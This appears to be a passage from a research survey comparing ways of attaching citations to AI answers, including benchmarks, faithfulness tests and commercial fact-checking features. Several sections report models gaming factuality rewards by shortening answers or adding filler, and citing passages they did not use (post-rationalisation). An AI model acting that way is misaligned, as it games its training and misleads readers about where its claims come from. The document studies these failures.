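By these figures, Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims by about 78%, from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, and supported claims by 49%. Nearly all the refusals were about people for whom the ordinarily trained model had invented facts. On a second test, with 500 subjects from many fields, the share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, and the model refused 55 times, including on some well-known subjects. The average score on four general tests (coding, mathematics, following instructions and common misconceptions)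 fell by less than a point.

The FActScore for biographies rose far more, from 34.1 to 76.4, because Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported. The 252 refusals account for about 50 of those 76 points, so the researchers describe the result as a more cautious policy rather than better writing at the same level of detail.

### Why a reward for each claim can shorten answers

Reinforcement learning uses verdicts more directly. The model writes an answer, a checker scores its claims, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These rewards score the answer and do not teach the model to cite (see the section on whether a source found afterwards explains the answer).

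If the reward is the share of claims that are supported, an answer with one safe claim scores 100%, while an answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 90%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model can raise this reward by giving less detail. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by rewarding Qwen2.5-14B for the average truthfulness of its claims, as estimated by a model trained on checked claims. In one test, precision rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but recall, with *K* = 32, fell from 0.66 to 0.37. On another set of questions, an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers only 36.8% of the time.

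Their remedy also rewards coverage. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the untrained model, check the claims against Wikipedia and compile the supported ones into a checklist. During training, part of the model's reward is for including facts from the checklist. This kept recall at 0.68 and raised precision to 0.55, and the judge preferred the trained model's answers 94.6% of the time. Because the checklist contains only claims the model could already produce, this method helps the model use what it knows but doesn't teach it new facts.

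Other researchers control length directly. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training on pairs of answers in which one is more accurate but the lengths differ by less than 10%, so the model cannot learn that shorter is better. One of the rewards tested in *Only Say What You Know* (2026) adds points for the number of supported claims and for relevance.

Rewarding the number of supported claims can have the opposite effect. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward based on the numbers of supported and total claims, with a small term for relevance. The reward rose with the number of "filler" claims, which are true but do not address the question. About two-fifths of the long answers contained filler, regardless of the training method. SAFE's relevance test would help if it could exclude this filler without also removing relevant claims.

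## A direct comparison with citing while writing

Researchers tested the systems in the earlier sections in different ways, so their scores don't show whether finding sources for a finished draft works better than citing while writing. In 2025, Saxena and colleagues ran both kinds of method on the same datasets. They recommend drafting first for most high-stakes uses, but their results only partly support that advice.

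### Eight methods on four datasets

The study covers four methods of each kind: a bare prompt, a model trained for citation, plain retrieval, and a more elaborate "advanced" method. All but one use Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The datasets are:

- ALCE, a benchmark of 3,000 questions that Gao, Yen and colleagues compiled to test numbered citations
- LongBench-Cite, 1,000 questions about long documents
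- REASONS, 12,723 items in which the task is to find the paper that a scientific sentence cites
- FEVER, 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia

Under ALCE's own scoring, a citation lowers the precision score if it cannot support the statement alone and the other citations are enough without it. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that this penalises thorough citing. Saxena and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing citations with a reference list.

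Their advanced draft-first method is Citation-Enhanced Generation (CEG), described in *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024). CEG splits the draft into sentences and finds the Wikipedia passages closest in meaning to each. A language model then labels each sentence factual or nonfactual. Factual sentences receive the passages as citations. If any sentence is labeled nonfactual, the model receives the nonfactual sentences and their passages and writes a new answer, which goes through the same check, up to a set number of attempts. RARR, by contrast, edits the existing draft.

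The judge is a weak point because it is prompted to decide whether a sentence contains errors "with the help of" the passages, so it could approve a sentence from memory and attach a passage that does not support it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the judge relies on the model's own knowledge. On 532 pieces of text from a factuality test, CEG with GPT-4 rejected 54.4% of the false ones (roughly 80) and 14.5% of the true ones (roughly 56). In a test of recognising invented answers, CEG reached 69.5% accuracy and retrieving first reached 61.4%, but asking the model to reason step by step without searching gave 68.6%.

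CoT Citation, the advanced method for citing while writing, combines retrieved evidence with step-by-step reasoning and adds a step meant to ensure there are enough citations. In the results below, correctness is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall.

| Dataset | Coverage, citing while writing (%) | Coverage, draft-first (%) | Correctness, citing while writing (%) | Correctness, draft-first (%) |
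|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 37 | 75 | 21 | 42 |
| LongBench-Cite | 65 | 78 | 12 | 12 |
| REASONS | 97 | 99 | 27 | 26 |
| FEVER | 27 | 74 | 94 | 77 |

(The text of the paper gives 75% for the last figure, but the detailed results give 76.6%.)

Two specialists from a university library also rated 100 outputs for each method on each dataset. On average, they found every claim supported in 78% of draft-first outputs and 69% of cite-while-writing outputs. Invented citations appeared in 37% of draft-first outputs and 41% of cite-while-writing outputs.

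Retrieval made a larger difference than the choice between the two methods. On FEVER, adding it to a bare prompt raised correctness from 27% to 77% for citing while writing and from 21% to 67% for drafting first. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend retrieval with either method, and drafting first as the default for high-stakes work. They reserve citing while writing for tasks where precision matters most, such as strict verification of single claims.

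### Problems with the scores

The main argument for drafting first is coverage, but it is unclear what the coverage score measures. Saxena and colleagues define coverage as the proportion of reference citations present in the response, which is almost exactly how they define recall. Yet CEG has 75% coverage and 32% recall on ALCE, while CoT Citation has 27% coverage and 88% recall on FEVER. In one chart they label the score "entailed coverage", so it may measure how much of the text follows from the evidence. Measured by recall, the advanced draft-first method finds more of the listed sources on ALCE (32% against 18%) but fewer on the other three datasets.

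The two approaches were also given different tasks. On FEVER, the draft-first methods received a finished claim and only had to attach a source, while the citing-while-writing methods had to generate both the statement and its citation. Citing while writing had higher correctness on FEVER despite this harder task. On REASONS, the draft-first methods again worked on existing text, while the others had to rewrite the sentence using a list of candidate titles. Half of the datasets therefore do not test the drafting step.

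CEG and CoT Citation differ in much more than the order of work. The plain retrieval methods are a closer match:

| Dataset | Coverage, citing while writing (%) | Coverage, draft-first (%) | Correctness, citing while writing (%) | Correctness, draft-first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 34 | 62 | 32 | 34 |
| LongBench-Cite | 58 | 78 | 17 | 9 |
| REASONS | 80 | 81 | 28 | 27 |
| FEVER | 70 | 75 | 77 | 67 |

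Here the 21-point lead in correctness on ALCE shrinks to two points, and citing while writing does better on the other three datasets. CoT Citation was less correct than plain retrieval on every dataset except FEVER, so it is a poor example of its approach.

One result casts doubt on the ALCE scores in general. The draft-first method with a bare prompt and no retrieval scored 88% for correctness and 100% for precision, more than twice the correctness of any method with retrieval. An 8-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to name the right source from memory every time. Saxena and colleagues do not explain the result, and a scoring error seems more plausible than a real advantage.

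The human ratings also need careful interpretation. The paper's "answer correctness" rating measures whether the cited evidence supports every claim, so an answer that faithfully repeats a false source passes. A citation counts as invented if it points outside the dataset's reference collection, even if the source exists. Since 78% and 37% add up to 115%, at least 15% of the draft-first outputs must have had both full support and an "invented" citation. The averages also cover different mixes of tasks, because one trained model ran on two datasets and the other on only one.

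### Choosing the source before writing the sentence

Saxena and colleagues left out methods that choose the evidence before writing each sentence, which may be the strongest alternatives to drafting first. One is "Attribute First, then Generate", which writes each sentence from snippets it has already selected. Slobodkin and colleagues compared how long people took to check its output with how long they took to check the output of an ALCE prompt, which cites whole documents while writing. Both methods used Google's Gemini.

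| Task | Method | Sentences fully supported (%) | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Citing while writing | 89.3 | 47 |
| Summaries | Snippets first | 79.9 | 22 |
| Questions | Citing while writing | 87.6 | 59 |
| Questions | Snippets first | 94.4 | 35 |

Short citations cut checking time by 53% on summaries and 41% on questions. Support was lower on summaries partly because the citations included so little text. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the snippet or an adjacent one, so a reader who opened the document would find them quickly. Raters found the answers slightly less helpful than the baseline's, scoring them 4.5 out of 5 against 4.7.

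*Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReClaim, a method that alternates between quoting and writing. To give the height of the Eiffel Tower, it would first copy the visitor guide's sentence that gives the figure of 330 metres, then write its own sentence from the quotation. One model is given all the retrieved passages and picks the quotations. A second model writes each claim and is given only the quotations and claims so far, so it has less opportunity to add details from elsewhere.

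The system guarantees exact quotations by constraining the model's output. It stores the source sentences as a tree of word pieces, and at every step the model can choose only a piece that continues one of those sentences. A prompted version without this constraint matched the sources only about 72% of the time.

When ReClaim used Llama 3 8B, an automatic judge found that its quotations supported 87.7% of claims on ALCE's ambiguous factual questions and 84.3% on its requests for explanations. ChatGPT with an ALCE prompt scored 74.5% and 57.8%. A version of ReClaim that trained one model to write everything in a single pass scored 65.4% and 59.3%, so restricting what the writer sees probably matters a good deal. On the explanations, however, ReClaim's answers contained only 16.8% of the expected key claims, compared with 21.3% for ChatGPT's. ReClaim's citations were about a fifth as long as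 ALCE's. Xia and colleagues infer that they are faster to check, but did not time anyone checking them.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) tested a draft-first system, which neither of the other experiments did. In the study, 31 people evaluated answers to 480 questions. GPT-4 either answered from memory, after which a Google service found citations, or built its answer from quotations and then rewrote it with varying freedom.

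When quotations came first, 95% to 100% of citations supported at least one claim in their sentence. That share was significantly lower for the draft-first system, and its citations fully supported only 43.4% of sentences. On two of the four sets of questions, the Google service could choose from the same supplied passages as the quoting system, so missing sources probably don't fully explain the difference.

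People took about three times as long to check a draft-first sentence as a quoted one. Part of that gap comes from wording rather than the order of work, since just paraphrasing the quotations added over 40% to the checking time. The draft-first system also attached 3.1 citations per cited sentence, compared with 1.2 for quotations.

However, quotations can fail to answer a question directly. When asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoting system gave four quotations about the films and their directors but didn't state that the answer was no. The freer rewrites answered directly, and people rated them more useful.

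### Cost and delay

Despite the extra computing for a second pass, the timings of Saxena and colleagues show that drafting first is not always slower.

| Dataset | Plain retrieval, citing while writing | Plain retrieval, draft-first | Advanced, citing while writing | Advanced, draft-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 6.5 s | 9.1 s | 17.2 s | 6.1 s |
| LongBench-Cite | 5.5 s | 5.8 s | 17.5 s | 9.7 s |
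| REASONS | 4.1 s | 10.1 s | 9.6 s | 6.6 s |
| FEVER | 3.0 s | 2.8 s | 3.4 s | 2.4 s |

With plain retrieval, drafting first was slower on three of the four datasets. Among the advanced methods it was always faster, because CoT Citation reasons at length before it answers. Speed seems to depend more on the number of model calls and the amount of text they produce than on when the citations are added. Slobodkin and colleagues likewise say that their method is slower and uses more computing than writing in one go, since each step is a separate call. But it saved their readers 24 or 25 seconds of checking, longer than any delay in the table.

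A draft-first pipeline could save work by running searches only for sentences that need a source. In *Think Before You Attribute*, Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2025) trained a small classifier to predict whether a sentence needs no source, one or several, from features such as its length and number of names. Its accuracy was 95.7% on a dataset they had relabelled by hand, but 70.6% on the original version and 63.9% on a second, larger dataset, both no better than always guessing "one". The relabelling removed real errors, such as four citations for the amount of oxygen in the air, but a classifier in use would run on text that nobody has cleaned.

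### Newer models

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, June 2026) compares a draft-first method with ReClaim on three sets of questions, still using small models. The scores below measure how well the cited passages match the annotated evidence, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Documents per question | Draft-first, Gemma 3 12B | ReClaim, Gemma 3 12B | ReClaim, Qwen3 8B |
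|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (general knowledge) | 1.6 | 75.1 | 42.2 | 58.2 |
| ExpertQA (32 fields) | 3.3 | 32.7 | 13.1 | 33.6 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 5.0 | 16.8 | 10.3 | 44.0 |

Draft-first does better in every row when both methods use Gemma, but worse than ReClaim with Qwen in two of the three rows. The choice of model therefore matters at least as much as the design. Draft-first also had an easy search because it picked sentences from documents already matched to the question. On ASQA, it had fewer than two documents to choose from, so it was very unlikely to pick the wrong one.

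In a separate experiment, a system repaired citations that a model had written with its answer. When a quotation was slightly wrong, the system replaced it with the closest passage in the document that the model had named. On ASQA, this system raised Qwen's passage score from 12.8 to 61.9, although some of the gain may have come from its ability to retry malformed answers.

Models much stronger than Llama 3.1 8B now cite nearly every claim when a prompt tells them to. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions based on guidelines for heart disease and diabetes, along with the relevant guideline sections. Each model had to attach an exact quotation to every claim as it wrote. Eleven did so for over 90% of claims, which suggests that citing while writing doesn't inherently lead to the low coverage seen with Llama 3.1 8B.

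Full support was much rarer. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, but its quotation gave only the dose and purpose. Zhang and colleagues then had another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, search the same guideline sections for the evidence that such partly supported claims lacked.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation (%) | Claims fully supported by quotations (%) | Fully supported after the second search (%) |
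|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

For Opus, the second search more than doubled the share of fully supported claims without changing the answer. The figures in the last column may be too high, because the model that searched also decided whether it had found enough evidence. Its judgments of the original quotations agreed well with those of two human annotators, but the annotators did not check the recovered evidence. A more explicit prompt would also close some of the gap without a second search. When told explicitly that quotations must support every point, most models improved, though not enough to eliminate the problem.

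This is good evidence for checking citations after writing, but not for drafting from memory, because the models had read the guidelines before they answered. The evidence found later could therefore have shaped their answers, which is impossible when a model drafts from memory (see the section on whether a source found afterwards explains the answer). No 2026 study has yet directly compared the two designs using a frontier model, the same search results and separate ratings for truth and support.

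Some systems cite while writing and then check the citations afterward. *DeepSurvey* (2026) describes a program for writing literature reviews that assigns papers to each section before it writes. After every paragraph, it checks the citations against those papers, and if it finds an error, it rewrites the paragraph using a record of the mistake. *Nomad* (2026) describes a research system that writes with citations and then runs an auditing prompt to remove, replace or add them. If the auditor finds no relevant source, it is instructed to leave the claim uncited and not to comment on the audit, so the reader gets no warning, as with RARR.

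## Whether a source found afterwards explains the answer

A citation normally implies that the claim came from the source. A draft-first pipeline adds the source after writing the claim, so Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call its citations "unfaithful to the model by design". They raised this objection in their 2024 preprint and developed it in the published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025).

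### What makes a citation faithful

Under Wallat and colleagues' definition, a faithful citation meets three conditions:

1. The document is one that the model retrieved as context for its answer.
2. The document supports the claim.
3. The document causally influenced the claim.

Most earlier evaluations tested only the second condition. To show why that is not enough, Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and given two documents. Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital, and document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites document 1. If it took the answer from that document, the citation is faithful. If it already knew the answer and then picked a document that supported it, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalisation. A reader cannot tell the two cases apart because the output is identical.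 A model that only matched the word "Berlin" might also cite document 2, which would be both incorrect and unfaithful.

Some citations in a draft-first pipeline can still meet the definition. In the Eiffel Tower example, the year 1889 came from the model's memory, so the encyclopedia entry fails the first and third conditions. But the height of 330 metres came from the visitor guide, which the second pass used to correct the draft. If a pipeline deletes every claim without a source, a claim's source also explains why the claim is still in the answer, though not how it got there.

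### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues ran their experiment on a model that reads documents before it answers, because they expected it to cite more faithfully than a draft-first pipeline. The model was Command R+, which the company Cohere had trained to cite retrieved documents. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it names Carl Weathers and cites passages 1 and 2.
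2. The researchers copy the cited words, "Carl Weathers", to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for them. In this example, they used an article on Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers again. This time it cites passages 1 and 2 and the Nixon article.

Irrelevant text should not affect a faithful citation if the answer stays the same, so the researchers count the third citation as post-rationalisation. They planted words in three kinds of passage:

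| Altered passage | Tests | Original statement reappeared | Altered passage cited | Share of reappearances | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The 57% is the share of the 476 tests in the first row in which the model repeated its statement and cited the altered passage for it. It shows how easily a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but it does not estimate how many of Command R+'s ordinary citations are unfaithful, since ordinary passages contain no planted words.

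The test also doesn't show that the answers came from memory. In the *Rocky* example, the model kept its two original citations and may well have read the actor's name in those passages. The extra citation suggests that the model chooses citations partly by matching words.

The published version adds a check on whether the altered passages could have supplied the answers. In the 273 cases in the first row, the model produced the original statement 57 times when given only the altered passage and 111 times when given only the documents it had first cited. The researchers had expected almost none from the altered passages and many more from the cited documents. They suggest that planted words may act as a hint and that some of the original citations may also have been unfaithful.

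The 57% figure does not measure how faithfully a model cites when it writes text and citations in one pass. *c4ai-command-r-plus*, Cohere Labs' documentation for the model, describes the four-step prompt template that Wallat and colleagues used. The model lists the relevant documents, lists those it will cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes it again with citations. Command R+ therefore drafted first and cited second, although it had access to the documents throughout. Cohere also offers a faster mode that skips the uncited draft, but Cohere Labs says this makes citations somewhat less accurate.

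### A reproduction with a control

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They planted four consecutive words from the model's answer and added a control, in which the model receives the same passages without the planted words. The result is a difference:

attributable rate = share of claims citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

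In their main test, the altered passage is one the model received but did not cite for the claim. The control rate is zero by construction, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model always picks its most probable next word, so it gives its original answer again.

The control matters more when the researchers plant words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited such passages somewhere in its new answer in 100% of cases, because the original answer already cited them. The rate of 79% to 90% with the planted words therefore does not by itself show post-rationalisation. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the right claim, the attributable rate was 10.6% to 19.7%.

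The table gives the main results for Qwen and for three search agents that other researchers had trained from it.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Search-R1 (%) | ReSearch (%) | R-Search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan give a pooled rate of 10.7%, from a calculation they had not planned. However, their counts for Qwen add up to 170 of 1,987 claims, or 8.6%, and they do not explain the discrepancy. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, which uses web pages instead of Wikipedia and has longer answers. The data cannot show which of these differences lowered the rate.

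### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, Qwen named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. Qwen gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead of the Ledger article, which was still in the prompt.

Their prompt requires exactly one citation per sentence, so Qwen could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original one. Command R+ could fail the test more easily, by keeping its good citations and adding a bad one, as it did with Carl Weathers. This difference would tend to make Command R+'s rate higher.

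The studies also differ in which tests they count. Wallat and colleagues discarded tests in which the original statement did not reappear, whereas Khan and Bhuyan kept every test. Using all 702 tests would lower the 57% to 39%, so this difference explains only part of the gap. The models, retrieval methods and prompts also differ, so the two figures are not evidence that newer or smaller models cite more faithfully.

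The Ledger example also shows why the test is hard to interpret. A text about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to containing the claim, and Qwen's prompt included an instruction to use only the passages provided. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could be obedience rather than unfaithfulness. They have not checked by hand how often each explanation applies.

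### Rewards for correct answers

The three search agents were trained with reinforcement learning, mainly through rewards for a correct final answer. R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search. None of them cited sources measurably more faithfully than the original Qwen model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate was 3.0 percentage points worse.

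These rewards do not depend on whether a cited passage influenced the answer, so an agent that answers correctly gets the same reward even if it cites the wrong passage. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so it did not test them in the setting they had trained for.

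Other researchers have proposed rewards that cover more than the answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) warns that an agent can reach a correct answer by ignoring parts of the question or by a lucky invention. Its reward also considers whether the reasoning is complete and grounded in evidence. *SelfCite* (2025) comes closer to measuring influence, with a reward based on two differences in the probability *p* that the model gives to its own statement:

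necessity = log *p*(statement | all the text) − log *p*(statement | the text without the cited sentences)

sufficiency = log *p*(statement | only the cited sentences) − log *p*(statement | all the text)

Necessity is high if removing the cited sentences makes the statement much less likely, and sufficiency is close to zero or positive if the cited sentences alone keep the statement likely. Khan and Bhuyan suggest a simpler addition to training: run the planting test and penalise the model whenever its citation follows the planted words.

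### Citing while writing without using the passage

Changing a passage is a more direct way to test whether an answer came from it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a date or number in all the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value has used the passages, and one that repeats the original has answered from memory. After they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, a model still wrote 1037 and cited two of the altered passages.

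The six models tested had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and cited sources while writing. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the values that could be classified came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the memorised claims carried a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages. Bigger models of the same family also relied more on memory, though none of the models tested was close to the size of a frontier model.

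Abbas and colleagues emphasise that their test and Wallat and colleagues' detect different failures. Wallat and colleagues' planting test finds citations attached to the wrong passage, while Abbas and colleagues' test finds answers produced without the passages. Both tests are sensitive to details of the procedure. An early version of Abbas and colleagues' test left the true dates in the passages' titles, which raised the apparent failure rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 8.2% to 18.7%. Shifting dates by two to five years gave a rate of 4.6% for this model, and shifting them by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. The higher rate partly reflects the model rejecting absurd dates, which is reasonable.

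By this measure, citing while writing keeps much of its advantage over drafting from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but when given altered passages, it followed them instead of its memory for 191 of those values.

The cause of an answer is harder to identify when the model's memory and the passage agree. If either would have been enough to produce "Berlin", removing document 1 doesn't change the answer, even if the model took it from that document. This limits any test based on removing text. When Abbas and colleagues tried a version of the necessity score, it ranked a memorised claim as more suspicious than one taken from a passage 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

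Automatic checks of whether a source supports a claim did no better than guessing. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That explanation fits ordinary use but not their experiment, in which the altered passages contradicted the memorised claims, so a good checker should have detected the contradiction. With unaltered passages, even a perfect checker could not distinguish a memorised claim from one taken from the source, because the passage would support both.

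van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same question with a relevant document and an irrelevant one, then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which affected the decision to cite. Much depended on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda in a question about its capital. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive signals. Strengthening the components involved in citing restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers, which suggests that the model can decide to cite somewhat separately from answering. van Dort and Heuss studied only one small model, mostly with one document at a time, and did not trace how it produced the answer itself.

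A model's account of where it got its answer is unreliable without special training. In an experiment from *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a model without this training credited a passage 98% of the time when the passage had influenced its answer and 65% of the time when it had not. Training the model on examples of its own answers under changed conditions cut the rate of false credits to between 21% and 38%. The rate of correct credits fell slightly, to between 86% and 92%.

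### When the history of a claim matters

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish two reasons to name a source. Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports the output, and contributive attribution identifies training material that influenced it. Draft-first pipelines provide the corroborative kind. For a legal document written by a model, Worledge and colleagues want corroborative sources to confirm that it follows local law, and contributive ones to show which earlier documents it borrows from. *ContextCite* (2024) applies the same distinction to documents in a model's prompt.

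A source found afterwards is usually enough for a reader who opens it. Someone who wants to know when the Eiffel Tower opened can find 1889 in the encyclopedia entry and judge whether to trust it. The entry contains the same information however the model came up with the date. People also write down facts from memory and look up the reference later, which doesn't make the reference worthless.

Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. For checking facts, however, such a passage can provide more confirmation than one the claim was copied from. If a model copies a date from a page, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the page itself. If the model recalls the date and a search then finds it on a page, the agreement adds some evidence because the model's memory and the page are partly independent. They may not be fully independent, since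 the model may have learned the date from that page or a copy of it. The agreement is also weaker evidence if the query favoured pages that repeat the claim, which is the confirmation bias that RARR's designers warned about.

A claim can also be false even when its citation is faithful. When Abbas and colleagues changed the iPhone's release year to 1967 in the passages, a model answered that Apple released it on 29 June 1967 and cited two of those passages.

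Faithfulness matters more when readers cannot check the source, perhaps because it is behind a paywall or too technical. They may then trust an answer because it appears to come from a respected medical guideline. If the model wrote the answer from memory and a program attached the guideline afterwards, the reader is relying on the model's memory and on whatever check the second pass made. Wallat and colleagues are especially concerned about law and medicine for this reason, though they acknowledge that they have not measured how unfaithful citations affect trust.

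Knowing where a claim came from also helps a reader decide what else to doubt after finding an error. If an answer was written from the visitor guide and the guide is wrong about the height, the reader has reason to check the other claims taken from it. In the draft-first example, both the wrong height of 350 metres and the 19 repaintings came from the model's memory. The wrong height is a reason to doubt the number of repaintings too, but separate citations for each claim would hide that both came from memory.

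Wallat and colleagues propose that a system should omit the citation when a claim comes from memory, or name "model memory" as the source. Omitting the citation would leave readers without a page to check and lose the coverage that Saxena and colleagues consider the main strength of drafting first. Labelling memorised claims is difficult when a model cites while writing, because they must first be detected. At best, 45% of the flags from Abbas and colleagues' detector were correct. A draft-first pipeline needs no detector, since every claim that the second pass leaves unedited came from the model's first draft. When the system finds a source for such a claim, it could use a label such as "written from memory; source found afterwards".

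## The second pass in commercial products, and an audit of medical answers

From 2023, people using Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini, could run a second pass by pressing a button below a reply to check its statements against Google Search. If the search found a match, Google attached a link but cautioned that the chatbot had not necessarily used that page, a warning much like "written from memory; source found afterwards". Anthropic and Microsoft have also built second passes, but theirs compare a text with documents already at hand instead of running a new search.

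### Google's double-check button

Gadgets To Use's *Validate Bard Response With Google Search* (2023) describes the steps in December 2023. The user clicked the Google logo under the reply, waited for the check, and then clicked any coloured statement to see the linked page. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, which uses Gemini as a design example, reports that progress messages such as "Evaluating Gemini's statements" appeared during the wait.

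The October 2024 version of Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* defines the colours. The last column applies them to the Eiffel Tower draft.

| Marking | Meaning | Link | Likely example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Search found content that is likely similar | Yes | The tower opened in 1889 |
| Orange | Search found content that is likely different, or nothing relevant | If available | The tower is 350 metres tall |
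| None | Too little information to evaluate, or not a factual statement | No | The tower is the most beautiful structure in Paris |

The claim about 19 repaintings is hard to classify. An article on repainting that gives no total could count as irrelevant, which would mark the claim orange, or as too little information, which would leave it uncoloured.

Orange therefore marked both contradicted claims and claims without evidence, and a reader had to click to find out which. Unmarked text included both opinions and facts that Google could not evaluate. The check also skipped computer code and some tables, so a table full of figures could be left unmarked. Green meant only that Google had found similar content, which is weaker than support. Google's help page gave no error rate for any of the colours.

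In March 2025 Google still advertised the double-checking feature as built-in fact checking. By October 2026 the feature's help page had become *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, which covers only a Sources button and no longer mentions double-checking. Google does not say there that it withdrew the feature, so it is unclear whether the older button is still available anywhere in Gemini.

The Sources button opens a panel of links to websites, the user's uploaded files, or any emails and documents the user has connected. Google describes these links as related to parts of the reply, and some replies have no links. The help page doesn't mention colours or any other warning for a source that disagrees with the reply.

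### Anthropic's citation agent

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described the Research feature of its chatbot Claude, in which a separate agent (a language model that uses tools in a loop) adds citations. A lead agent plans the work and creates subagents that search in parallel. The lead agent combines their findings and decides whether to search further. Once it has enough information, a "CitationAgent" receives the research report and the documents and identifies where citations belong.

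The report is based on retrieved documents, so its citations can be faithful, but Anthropic doesn't describe any record of which document the lead agent relied on for each sentence.

The user receives the report with its citations. Anthropic writes that the last step ensures every claim is properly attributed, but it publishes no figures for this and doesn't explain what happens to a claim that none of the documents supports. Such a claim could stay in the report without a citation, as about a quarter of the sentences in DM-Lab's submitted answers did.

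Anthropic did grade citations internally, using a language model to score each report on several criteria, including whether its claims matched the sources and whether the cited sources matched the claims. Human testers also noticed that early agents consistently chose pages designed to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic PDFs. A citation agent can't fix this, because it works with whatever the subagents collected. Anthropic instead added guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts.

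### Microsoft's check against supplied documents

Microsoft sells this kind of check to software developers. According to Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a developer sends the service a language model's text along with "grounding sources", such as a company's product manual. The service doesn't search for other sources, so it marks a true statement as ungrounded if the manual doesn't include it, and passes a false statement that matches the manual.

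The service returns a yes or no to the developer's program, along with the proportion of the text that is ungrounded and the ungrounded words, which are "12/hour" in the sample output in Microsoft's *Quickstart*. According to a March 2024 Microsoft post, a specially trained model inside the service classifies each claim as entailed by the source, refuted by it or neutral. But the basic output doesn't distinguish a refuted claim from one the source never mentions, although a slower mode adds explanations. The developer decides what users see, which may be a warning, a rewritten answer or nothing.

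The service can also rewrite ungrounded text. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024) announced this feature as a preview on Microsoft's Azure blog. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate. The draft answer gives 5%, but the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%."

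The new figure matches the source, but the answer no longer gives its date. A customer who read the answer in late 2026 would take a rate from 2024 for the current one and would see no sign that a program had changed the figure. Microsoft advises developers to supply the most recent and reliable sources, which helps only if they keep updating them.

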